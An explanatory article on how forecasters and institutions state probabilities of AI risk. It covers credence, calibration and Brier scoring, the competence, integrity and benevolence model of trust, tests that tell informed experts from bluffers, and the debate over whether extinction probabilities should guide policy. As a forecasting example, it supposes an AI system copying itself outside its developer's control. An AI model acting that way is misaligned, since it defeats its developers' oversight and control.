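# Communicating Uncertainty About AI Risks and Its Effect on Trust in Institutions

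## What does it mean to be calibrated about an AI risk, and what is trust in an institution?

Communicating uncertainty about AI risk means telling people what harm artificial intelligence may do and how sure one is of it. AI companies, governments, researchers and campaigners all do this. Their claims may be about the present, such as whether a system can already help a novice make a weapon, or about the future, such as whether people will lose control of systems more capable than humans. Few of these claims can be certain, and most listeners cannot check them, so they judge the speaker as well as the claim.

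Research on communicating uncertainty predates the current debate about AI. In *Theories of Uncertainty Communication*, Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) reviewed 413 experiments on how people respond to statements of uncertainty and found that the field is rooted largely in medicine and psychology. Understanding these experiments requires some terms from statistics to describe a well-judged claim, and some from philosophy and the study of organisations to describe trust.

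### Probability as degree of belief

A probability of an AI catastrophe has to be a credence, meaning a particular person's or organisation's degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 100%. A weather forecaster can base a 70% chance of rain on thousands of similar days, but there is no comparable record for the arrival of advanced AI. People in AI circles half-jokingly call a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or something comparable their p(doom).

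Philosophers have long tied credence to betting. On the analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, a person's credence in an event is the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks 20 pence is a fair price for a bet that pays £1 has a credence of 20%. This definition is hard to apply to a catastrophe that would end the world, because nobody could use the winnings. The usual solution is to ask what price the person considers fair, whether or not they would place the bet.

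Credences also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose an official gives a 10% chance that the first AI catastrophe will come from misuse, a 10% chance that it will come from an accident, and only a 15% chance that it will come from one or the other. If each bet pays £1, a bettor can sell the official the two separate bets for 20 pence in total, buy the combined bet from the official for 15 pence, and keep 5 pence whatever happens. But consistency is a weak test, because a person can have consistent credences and still be 99.9% sure of something absurd. In 1926, the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed tying credences to how often things actually happen. In his example, the best credence that a given yellow toadstool is unwholesome is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

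### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Ramsey's answer is the idea behind calibration. A speaker is calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance come true, and likewise for every other probability they use. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts the calibration of weather forecasters and foreign policy experts. Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that when American weather forecasters gave a 70% chance of rain, it rained 70% of the time. Philip Tetlock collected probabilities from foreign policy experts for years and found them generally overconfident. Events they were sure would happen often didn't, and they ruled out events that did happen.

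Calibration belongs to a set of claims. A single outcome cannot establish it, which matters a great deal for risks without precedent.

It is also surprisingly cheap. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. One forecaster says 100% on odd days and 0% on even days. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but only one of them is any help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. The 50% forecaster is reciting the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. Someone who knew that one in ten publicised AI hazards materialises within five years could do the same, put 10% on every hazard and be perfectly calibrated, with no idea which ones to worry about. (The one in ten is invented.)

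A forecaster does not even need to know the base rate to be calibrated. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a randomised procedure can guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) concludes from this that calibration alone cannot distinguish expertise from an uninformative procedure.

### The Brier score

A better test is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

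Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given to each claim and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a speaker makes ten claims about AI, gives each a 90% probability, and six come true, each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33. If the speaker had said 60% each time, each true claim would have added 0.16 and each false one 0.36, for a score of 0.24.

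Foster and Hart explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into the sum of a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score measures the squared gap between each stated figure and the share of claims given that figure that came true, which here is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. The refinement score is the variance in outcomes among claims given the same figure, which depends on how well the speaker sorted likely claims from unlikely ones. The table adds two more speakers judging the same ten claims.

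| What the speaker said | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 50% for all ten | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four came true), 40% for five (two came true) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The speaker who said 90% scored worse than one who said 50% every time. The speaker who could tell stronger claims from weaker ones scored best, but was still wrong fairly often.

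The Brier score also gives speakers a reason to report what they believe. A speaker who thinks an event is 60% likely gets the best expected score by saying 60%. Raising the figure to attract attention, or lowering it to avoid a fuss, makes the expected score worse.

### Overconfidence runs both ways

Being overconfident means stating a probability nearer to 0 or 100% than the evidence warrants. People often use the word for those who sound the alarm, but those who reassure can be overconfident too. In a hypothetical case where the evidence supports a 20% chance of a major AI-enabled attack on a power grid within ten years, a campaigner who says "this is coming, 95%" is overconfident, and so is an executive who says "there is no realistic prospect of this, 1% at most".

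Over many such claims, the campaigner would have the worse calibration score, about 0.56 against the executive's 0.04. But saying 1% where 20% is right, as the executive does, understates the danger twentyfold, and a grid operator who believed it might take no precautions. The Brier score measures only the distance between probabilities and outcomes, while the harm an error does depends on the decision someone makes because of it.

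Experts can give grave warnings about a risk they think is unlikely. In October 2005, with avian flu spreading, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues asked public health experts how likely the virus was to begin passing efficiently between humans within three years. Most said around 10%. Technology experts, who were well informed but not health specialists, gave higher figures. *Communicating Uncertainty* suggests that they had probably seen how worried the health experts were and assumed a high probability. But a 10% chance was reason enough to worry, given an expected death rate of 15% among those infected. The extensive press coverage never gave the probability. An AI researcher who calls a risk "extremely serious" without giving a probability likewise leaves listeners to guess it from how worried the researcher sounds.

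### Uncertainty about what?

So far the uncertainty has been about whether an event will happen. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden et al., 2019) offers a wider framework that sorts uncertainty by its object. The object can be a fact, which is either true or false; a number, such as the size of an effect; or the science, meaning the model or hypothesis used to interpret the evidence. The paper's example is a coin that has been tossed and covered. Whether it shows heads is uncertainty about a fact, and the obvious credence is a half. Whether a half is exactly right is uncertainty about a number, since a coin that starts heads-up lands heads-up about 51% of the time. There is also uncertainty about the science, because a coin that came from a trickster may have two heads, in which case the model of a fair coin is wrong.

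They also distinguish direct from indirect uncertainty. Direct uncertainty is about the fact, number or hypothesis itself, and a speaker can express it as a probability or a range. Indirect uncertainty is about the quality of the supporting evidence. A medical review they quote reports both. It expresses direct uncertainty by estimating that a cancer treatment multiplies the risk of dying in a given period by 0.94, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.06. It addresses indirect uncertainty by rating the evidence as high quality. The same interval would be much less reliable if it came from poor studies.

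As a hypothetical example, an AI company might publish this claim: "Our new model raises a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 10% to about 25%."

- **Fact:** whether any participant in the company's trial completed the procedure with the model's help. The company can look this up, provided it has defined "completed".
- **Number:** the 25%. A direct statement of uncertainty would give a range, say from 15% to 40%.
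- **Science:** whether success in a supervised trial with harmless materials predicts success in a real attempt. No range around the 25% covers this.
- **Indirect uncertainty:** the trial had forty participants, the company ran it, and nobody has repeated it.

A press release that gave the range of a risk estimate but left out the limits of the underlying evidence would look careful and still mislead readers. Van der Bles and colleagues describe a similar case before the invasion of Iraq. British intelligence assessments contained warnings about the limits of the evidence for Iraqi weapons programmes, but the government's public dossier of September 2002 either dropped them or did not make them clear enough. People can also confuse the strength of the evidence with the size of the risk. The International Agency for Research on Cancer puts processed meat in the same category as cigarettes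 because the evidence that each causes cancer is equally convincing, but many people think this means the two are equally dangerous.

Van der Bles and colleagues built the framework for things people could in principle find out now, mostly about the past or present. This limits its use for AI forecasts, which also depend on chance and other people's future choices. If the company also said there was a 5% chance of someone using the model in an attack within three years, better laboratory trials would reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

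Some scholars doubt that such a figure means anything. Lammers and colleagues place uncertainty on a scale from shallow, where probabilities are measurable, as with dice, to deep, where one can list possible outcomes but cannot meaningfully attach numbers to them. For deep uncertainty they recommend scenarios, and their example is future pandemics, which is very nearly what the flu experts of 2005 put numbers on. *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that, whatever the philosophical merits, people with decisions to make need numbers, or words with agreed numerical equivalents. The two positions are closer than they look, because a credence of 10% can be a real state of mind, and useful to a listener, even when it rests on very thin evidence. The speaker should then give the listener both the figure and the indirect uncertainty, meaning an account of how thin the evidence is.

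### Belief, trust and trustworthiness

Trusting a source differs from believing one of its claims, because trust carries over to the source's next claim. A reader may believe the company's claim about novices without trusting the company, since an admission that harms the speaker's own sales is credible even from a speaker the reader generally doubts. A person may also rely on a national statistics office and still suspect that this month's unemployment figure is wrong.

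Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control it. This describes the public's position towards an AI developer fairly well, since hardly anyone outside the company can inspect its systems. Under this definition, trust also requires more than predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment, but they have good reason not to make themselves vulnerable by reporting problems.

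Trust is an attitude of the listener, while trustworthiness is a property of the speaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* stresses that either can exist without the other. A person may have good evidence for trusting someone who does not deserve it. An institution may test its systems carefully, report honestly and still be widely distrusted. A more likeable spokesperson can raise trust without changing the testing, so a poll showing high trust is not evidence that the institution has earned it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose argument REF's *O'Neill 1* summarises, holds that people should aim to place and refuse trust intelligently, which requires judging a speaker's competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand.

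The phrase "in the matter at hand" is important because people rarely trust anyone with everything. Someone might trust a laboratory to measure what its model can do but not to say how strictly the government should regulate such models.

### Competence, integrity and benevolence

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of proposed grounds for trust to three. Competence, which they call "ability", is skill in the relevant domain. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable, so most people would not say that a firm had integrity if it consistently pursued profit at any cost. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Aristotle had a similar list for orators. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, built a questionnaire on similar grounds, covering an expert's competence,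 adherence to scientific standards and good intentions.

Mayer and colleagues were describing trust between two individuals, and their account fits institutions less closely. Competence carries over, because an institution has a record and a staff. Benevolence is harder to apply, since a company has no feelings towards anyone, and listeners presumably judge the motives and incentives of its leaders instead.

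Perceived competence, integrity and benevolence can vary separately, so admitting uncertainty has no obvious effect on trust. Suppose the company adds: "We do not know whether our safeguards would stop a determined expert." People tend to treat precision as a sign of expertise, so some will think the company less competent. Others will reason that a dishonest company would have kept quiet, and will think better of its integrity. The company could seem more or less benevolent, since people may read the sentence as respect for the public or as an excuse prepared in advance. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* (Recchia, Moser and Freeman, 2024) draws this implication from the model, that an admission may raise perceived integrity while lowering perceived competence for at least some people. Experimental results are mixed, although Koetke, Schumann and colleagues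 found that people trusted scientists more when a description presented them as intellectually humble.

The effect of admitting uncertainty may then depend largely on whether the speaker lacks a reputation for competence or for warmth. Recchia and colleagues cite a conjecture by van der Bles and colleagues that a speaker whom people already consider competent but cold could seem warmer by admitting uncertainty and lose little else. A speaker with no reputation for competence has less credibility to rely on. Of the 413 experiments that Lammers and colleagues reviewed, 304 varied the format of the uncertainty and only 14 took the communicator's characteristics into account, so there is little evidence about such differences between speakers.

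## Can anyone tell whether a claim about an unprecedented risk was calibrated?

Nobody can tell from a single claim. If a researcher gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance by 2040 and none happens by then, the 10% may have been about right, much too high or too low. The article in Issues in Science and Technology points out that one event can refute only a probability of 0 or 100%, which makes any other figure "something of a hedge". It takes many outcomes to judge calibration. A single outcome can still shift a listener's confidence from one speaker towards another, and the size of the shift depends heavily on how sure the speakers were.

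### How many claims it takes

A speaker might give every claim a 90% probability but be right 75% of the time in the long run. Listeners see only the hits and misses so far, which depend partly on luck. If 90% were accurate, the share of true claims among n claims would typically differ from 90% by about one standard error, √(0.9 × 0.1 / n). The table compares the standard error with the 15-point gap between 90% and 75%.

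| Number of claims | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 points | 1.6 |
| 25 | 6.0 points | 2.5 |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 3.5 |

Statisticians conventionally want a gap of about two standard errors before they stop attributing it to chance, so ten claims are too few. A calibrated speaker would get three or more of them wrong about 7% of the time, and the overconfident speaker would get nine or ten right about a quarter of the time. Fifty claims leave little doubt, since a calibrated speaker would get thirteen or more wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

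This arithmetic assumes that the claims succeed or fail independently, which is optimistic for claims about AI. Predictions about job losses and cyberattacks both depend on how fast AI systems improve, and a speaker who misjudges that will get many of them wrong. If every pair of claims has a correlation of just 0.2, fifty claims provide about as much information as five independent ones.

The smaller the probabilities a speaker gives, the more warnings it takes to check whether they are calibrated. If a calibrated speaker gave 29 independent warnings, each at 10%, there would be a slightly less than 5% chance that none came true, so that outcome would be fair evidence of exaggeration. For warnings at 1%, it would take about 300 to provide the same evidence. Nobody has given 300 independent warnings of AI catastrophe with dates that have already passed.

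### What one outcome says about a speaker

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says how far one outcome should move a listener who is choosing between two speakers, A and B:

odds on A after the outcome = odds on A before × (probability A gave to what happened ÷ probability B gave to what happened)

Suppose a listener thinks two speakers are equally likely to be right about the chance of a catastrophe. One says 10%, the other says 0.1%, and the catastrophe doesn't happen. The speakers gave that outcome 90% and 99.9%, so the odds between them are now 0.9 to 0.999, and the listener's confidence in the 10% speaker falls from 50% to about 47%. If the speakers had instead given an event 95% and 30%, and it didn't happen, the odds would be 0.05 to 0.70, and confidence in the 95% speaker would fall from 50% to about 7%.

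| Speakers compared | Confidence in the higher figure if the event happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 10% against 0.1% | 99% | 47% |
| 95% against 30% | 76% | 7% |

The 10% speaker would need about 25 separate outcomes of this kind without a catastrophe to lose as much credibility as the 95% speaker loses after one. Confident claims, including confident reassurances, therefore put far more reputation at risk than low-probability warnings do. Someone who puts a catastrophe at 0.1% gains almost no credibility each time it fails to happen, but if it does happen, their credibility relative to the 10% speaker falls to 1% of what it was.

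This also means that the most likely outcome, no disaster, is weak evidence about which of two people is right, even when their estimates differ a hundredfold. A government would presumably act very differently on a 10% risk than on a 0.1% risk, but a decade without a disaster would give it little reason to believe one estimate over the other.

In *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts*, Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) derive the same calculation from three conditions for a fair test between two forecasters. The test should ignore who the forecasters are. Neither forecaster should have reason to expect that it will overwhelmingly favour the other. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it more probability than the rival did should have some chance of scoring higher. They prove that essentially only one test meets these conditions. That test divides the probability that one forecaster gave to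 everything that happened by the sum of the probabilities that both gave to it, which is Bayes' rule starting from even odds.

The test only ranks the forecasters. In Kavaler and Smorodinsky's example, a fair coin decides whether it rains, one forecaster always gives a 60% chance of rain, and another always gives 10%. The test will rank the 60% forecaster higher, although both are wrong.

Real listeners may react quite differently to a failed claim, but experts who expect anything like this reaction have a reason not to say exactly what they think. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Reputational cheap talk*, model an expert who wants to seem well informed to an audience that will compare the report with the outcome. Such an expert typically does not want to report truthfully, and can credibly convey only part of what they know. For this reason, a researcher who privately thinks an AI disaster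 is 60% likely within five years might call it "a serious possibility", a phrase that protects their reputation whatever happens but gives listeners little useful information.

### Extinction leaves nobody to keep score

All of this assumes that somebody eventually compares the claim with the outcome, which nobody could do after human extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports estimates from Metaculus, a forecasting site where users earn points for accuracy. As of March 2026, their mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, including about 3 percentage points from AI. The paper repeats a warning that such estimates are probably too optimistic, because "points won't matter if everybody dies". A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *some global catastrophic risk estimates*, quotes a half-joking user who recommends entering the lowest probability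 the site allows.

Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives extinction a probability p receives a penalty of p² if humanity survives and (1 − p)² if it does not. Nobody would be left to apply the second penalty, so a forecaster gets the best score by reporting a probability of zero, whatever they believe.

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, which organisers can check at once. In one of their studies, which used questions whose answers could be checked, forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the method as a supplement to ordinary scoring, but acknowledge that the gains in knowledge may be modest and extend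 only one to five years ahead.

Forecasters can agree for reasons unrelated to the truth. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered a survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human AI researchers' answers to the same question had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models would predict each other's answers well, but they learned from much the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk from AI.

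### Warnings can prevent what they foretell

A warning that succeeds in preventing harm can look false afterwards. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a deliberately simple example from Covid-19 in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. If forecasters put the chance of many cases above a half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. If they put it at a half or less, the government does nothing and there are many cases. No probability they announce will be correct. Boeken and colleagues call this the prophet's dilemma.

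In milder cases a correct figure exists, but the forecaster gets a better score by announcing a different one. Suppose an AI-enabled attack has a 40% chance if nobody warns of it, and publicly announcing a probability p lowers the chance to 0.4 − 0.3p because people take precautions. The honest announcement is about 31%, which is also the chance of an attack after people hear it. But announcing 34% gives the best expected Brier score, and it lowers the actual chance to about 30%. The exaggeration makes the absence of an attack more certain, which improves the expected score by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

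Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, under fairly mild assumptions, when a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast almost never matches what the forecaster believes after making it. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

Boeken and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts instead. The Covid forecaster can predict many cases without distancing and few with it, and be right about both. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures under several emissions scenarios. An equivalent AI forecast might be "a 20% chance of a major attack by 2030 if companies release such models without safeguards, and 3% with the safeguards we propose".

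But only one of those conditions will come about. If companies adopt the safeguards, nobody will learn whether the 20% was reasonable, and the forecaster could have said 60% without penalty. Chen and co-authors showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can still get honest conditional forecasts by choosing at random among all the options, so that each has some chance of being tried. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which describes that result, proposes competition between several forecasters as another remedy. Randomising may suit a company choosing between two web designs, but no government is going to decide at random whether to guard against a possible catastrophe in order to keep its forecasters honest.

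### Claims without a date

A claim with no date can never be proven wrong. The survey question that Kauk reused asks about "future AI advances", so a year without a catastrophe doesn't count against any answer to it. Dates matter even when two speakers give the same figure. A 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over the years from 2026, amounts to about 0.7% by the end of 2030. A 10% chance by 2030 is far more alarming and far more testable, though both would appear in a headline as "10%".

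*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an extinction probability is informative when the speaker states, along with a date, what counts as the bad outcome, what evidence supports the figure, and how people are assumed to be using AI in the meantime. Otherwise, two estimates may differ only because they assume different circumstances. If one researcher assumes that governments will step in and another assumes they won't, a listener who sees only 2% and 20% will think the two disagree about the technology.

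### Passing the test without knowing anything

Even a long and well-calibrated record would not prove that a speaker knew anything. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game against Nature. Nature can make any fixed forecasting rule miscalibrated by sending rain whenever the rule puts the chance of rain below a half and sunshine whenever it doesn't. But a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated in the long run without knowing anything about the weather, because Nature has to choose the weather before the forecaster makes the random choice.

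In a simple version of the trick, the forecaster uses whole percentages and keeps a tally of how often it rained after each one. If some percentage has been exactly right so far, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, it can't have rained too seldom after forecasts of 0% or too often after forecasts of 100%, so there must be two neighbouring percentages, say 40% and 41%, with too much rain after the lower and too little after the higher. The forecaster picks between them at random, with weights that make the two errors cancel. Rain then improves the 41% tally about as much as it harms the 40% tally, and a dry day does the reverse. The errors never build up, even though the forecaster uses only the tallies and no other information about the weather.

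Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, review proofs that the same flaw affects every test that uses only the forecasts and the outcomes and would rarely fail an expert who knew the truth. They imagine a tester, Alice, who pays an expert, Bob, for his theory and fines him more than the payment if the theory fails. The fine doesn't deter Bob even if he knows nothing, because he can be almost certain of passing.

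Later work offers several ways to catch Bob:

- **Ask for the whole theory.** Olszewski and Sandroni construct a test that Bob can't game, but he has to say in advance what he would forecast after every possible course of events.
- **Ask for a date.** In the test devised by Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010), in *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, the expert must name a date by which they will have learned enough to make a sharp prediction. An informed expert passes and a bluffer can't manipulate the result, provided that the theory is of a kind one can learn from data.
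- **Compare two experts.** *Comparative Testing of Experts* proves that a simple test based on reputation can identify which of two experts is informed. Kavaler and Smorodinsky add the proviso that the bluffer may survive by making nearly the same forecasts as the informed expert, in which case a listener loses little by following either.

Foster and Hart recommend that a tester also look at the Brier score, because randomising does not help sort likely events from unlikely ones. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) examines other scoring rules that reward honesty. Good calibration under the Brier score carries over to every such rule with a bounded penalty. The comparison of how well two forecasters sort events does not always carry over, so the choice of rule can determine which of two calibrated forecasters looks more expert.

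These theorems concern long sequences of forecasts, and nobody is likely to fake calibration about AI by randomizing thousands of predictions. In practice, the theorems help show what to ask of a speaker. A company that says "by June 2028 we will know whether our models can do this, and here is what we expect to find" has made a claim that others can check, as has a campaigner who answers the same dated questions as a critic. Forecasters have already scored many short-range predictions about AI in roughly this way, but predictions about extinction are much harder to score.

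### Should extinction probabilities guide policy?

The fullest case against using such figures is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in AI as Normal Technology. They accept that private companies may find the forecasts helpful, and object only to their use in public policy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a probability alone doesn't provide one. They see only a few ways a forecaster could provide that explanation.

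A forecaster could base an estimate on similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents, but nothing resembles extinction by AI. People have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, and neither helps much in estimating whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The forecaster could instead deduce the risk from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency changes with size, which lets them extrapolate to large ones, but no comparable theory covers technology and politics.

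This leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. Participants spent several months trying to persuade each other about the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate was 3%; a quarter of them gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on shorter-range questions, gave a median estimate of 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less.

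A track record may not help much in choosing between them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that exaggerating small risks barely changes a forecaster's overall score. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they judge. One always reports it, and the other does too, except when it is below 1%, in which case they report 1%. A judge would need about a trillion forecasts under the Brier score, or a hundred million under a logarithmic score, to have a 95% chance of seeing the first forecaster score better.

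Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters judge different events, and chance variation between the events outweighs the difference between the forecasters. If they judged the same events, roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. Looking only at the 1% forecasts would take far fewer, since about 300 in a row with no event is already suspicious. So exaggeration of small risks is detectable in principle, contrary to what the essay says. The essay's conclusion still holds for AI extinction, though, because there aren't even 300 comparable cases.

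Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score encourages unsure forecasters to give higher figures, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. That argument is weak for extinction, because nobody would be around to impose the penalty. A forecaster who wants a good score does better by giving a lower figure, which is the point of the joke on Metaculus.

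The best-known defence of such figures, Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* on Astral Codex Ten, predates the essay. Alexander argues that people will make claims about one-off events anyway, and that numbers are the clearest way to make them. "Unlikely" can cover both 5% and 25%, which might call for different decisions. He also argues that people can give a number without claiming expertise. They would put the chance of heads at 50% for both a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the figure can ask. Alexander adds that someone who knew nothing about AI would have to put its chance of destroying the world at 50%. Most people find that absurd, which shows that they do know something, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world.

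Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander in principle, but say they have an empirical objection, that these particular figures lack justification. Alexander's evidence doesn't really answer that objection. He points to forecasters with good records on questions whose answers eventually become known, such as whether a president will face impeachment. The dispute is over whether the same skill extends to extinction. For Narayanan and Kapoor, a brilliant record of forecasting elections is no reason to believe a forecaster who announces that aliens will land within a year.

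Defenders of subjective estimates can reply that people who disagree about extinction often disagree about nearer events as well. Suppose someone with a high p(doom) gives a 60% chance that an AI system will copy itself outside its developer's control within three years, and a sceptic gives 5%. A listener who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should put the worried speaker's chance of being right at about 30% if it doesn't happen and about 92% if it does. Either result would be much stronger evidence than another year without extinction. It bears on the larger question only so far as the two speakers' views of extinction depend on the nearer event, and they should say how much before they know the result.

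Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of nearer milestones, if the questions are good. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by exam performance, which in Narayanan and Kapoor's view is a poor measure of AI's effect on the world. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they decline to put probabilities on their own view and instead offer predictions, including that AI will continue to spread slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. That prediction can be at least partly checked, but it would be hard to score because it has no probability and no date beyond a timescale of decades.

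A reader of the original posting, on the newsletter AI Snake Oil, asked how, if nobody can estimate the risk, the authors could be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably make things worse. The authors answer in a footnote to the essay that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. This is a respectable political principle, but forecasting data cannot support it. Someone who thinks the burden falls on whoever creates a danger could accept every statistical point in the essay and still favour restrictions.

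Another reader raised a problem for both camps. If an asteroid were heading for Earth and people were sure to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but concluding that nobody needed to act would be disastrous. A policymaker needs to know how much a given measure would change the risk, and a single p(doom) doesn't contain that information. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise suggests looking for measures that work across a range of plausible conditions, and Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. This may be enough for measures with few downsides. A measure with serious downsides, such as halting the training of larger models, might be justified if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.01%, so whoever decides on it will be relying on some estimate of the risk, even if they don't state it.

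## How have confident claims about AI turned out?

Over the past few years, forecasting panels have mostly underestimated AI progress, while famous individuals have often expected too much too soon. Nearly all the claims that can be checked so far are about what AI can do and how much money it makes. Most claims about catastrophe can't be checked yet, and people's accuracy on short-range questions has not correlated with how likely they think a catastrophe is.

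### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, AI company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd thinks a listener who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

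Several of the forecasts come from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. The "task length" in the table is the time horizon measured by METR, which tests AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long humans take to do it, that AI completes 80% of the time.

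| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

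Todd was more optimistic than most about AI progress on both benchmarks, but the forecasts were still far too low. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, and AI had nearly reached that level more than three years early. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether a recent speed-up would last, so many of the forecasts were a compromise between the old trend and the new one. Todd also reports misreading the scale. On a steady curve of this kind, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

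Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in 2026 revenue for the leading AI companies may turn out too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Test scores, task lengths and revenue all depend on how fast AI improves, so these questions provide less evidence of a general bias than the same number of unrelated questions would. Forecasters may also err in different directions in different periods. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

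Still, the result complicates the common advice to discount forecasts from people with a stake in the outcome. In *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025), Todd argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, might arrive by 2030. A reader replied that company leaders' statements were "a weak data point" and preferred surveys of experts and superforecasters, one of which put the median date for AGI at 2081. Company leaders do have an obvious interest in sounding optimistic, but over the next 18 months their forecasts of AI progress were closer to the truth than those of the people with no such interest.

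### Too slow, or too sure?

A forecast can overestimate or underestimate progress, and it can also be overconfident, giving too little probability to what happened. Todd's best guess for the FrontierMath score was 32%, and from that number alone we can tell only that Todd underestimated progress. Whether Todd was also overconfident depends on the range around that guess.

The outcomes of three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell inside the stated range, and two fell outside. If each range was supposed to contain the answer 90% of the time, a calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about 8% of the time. With 80% ranges, that would happen about 26% of the time. Five forecasts are too few to tell whether Todd's were well calibrated.

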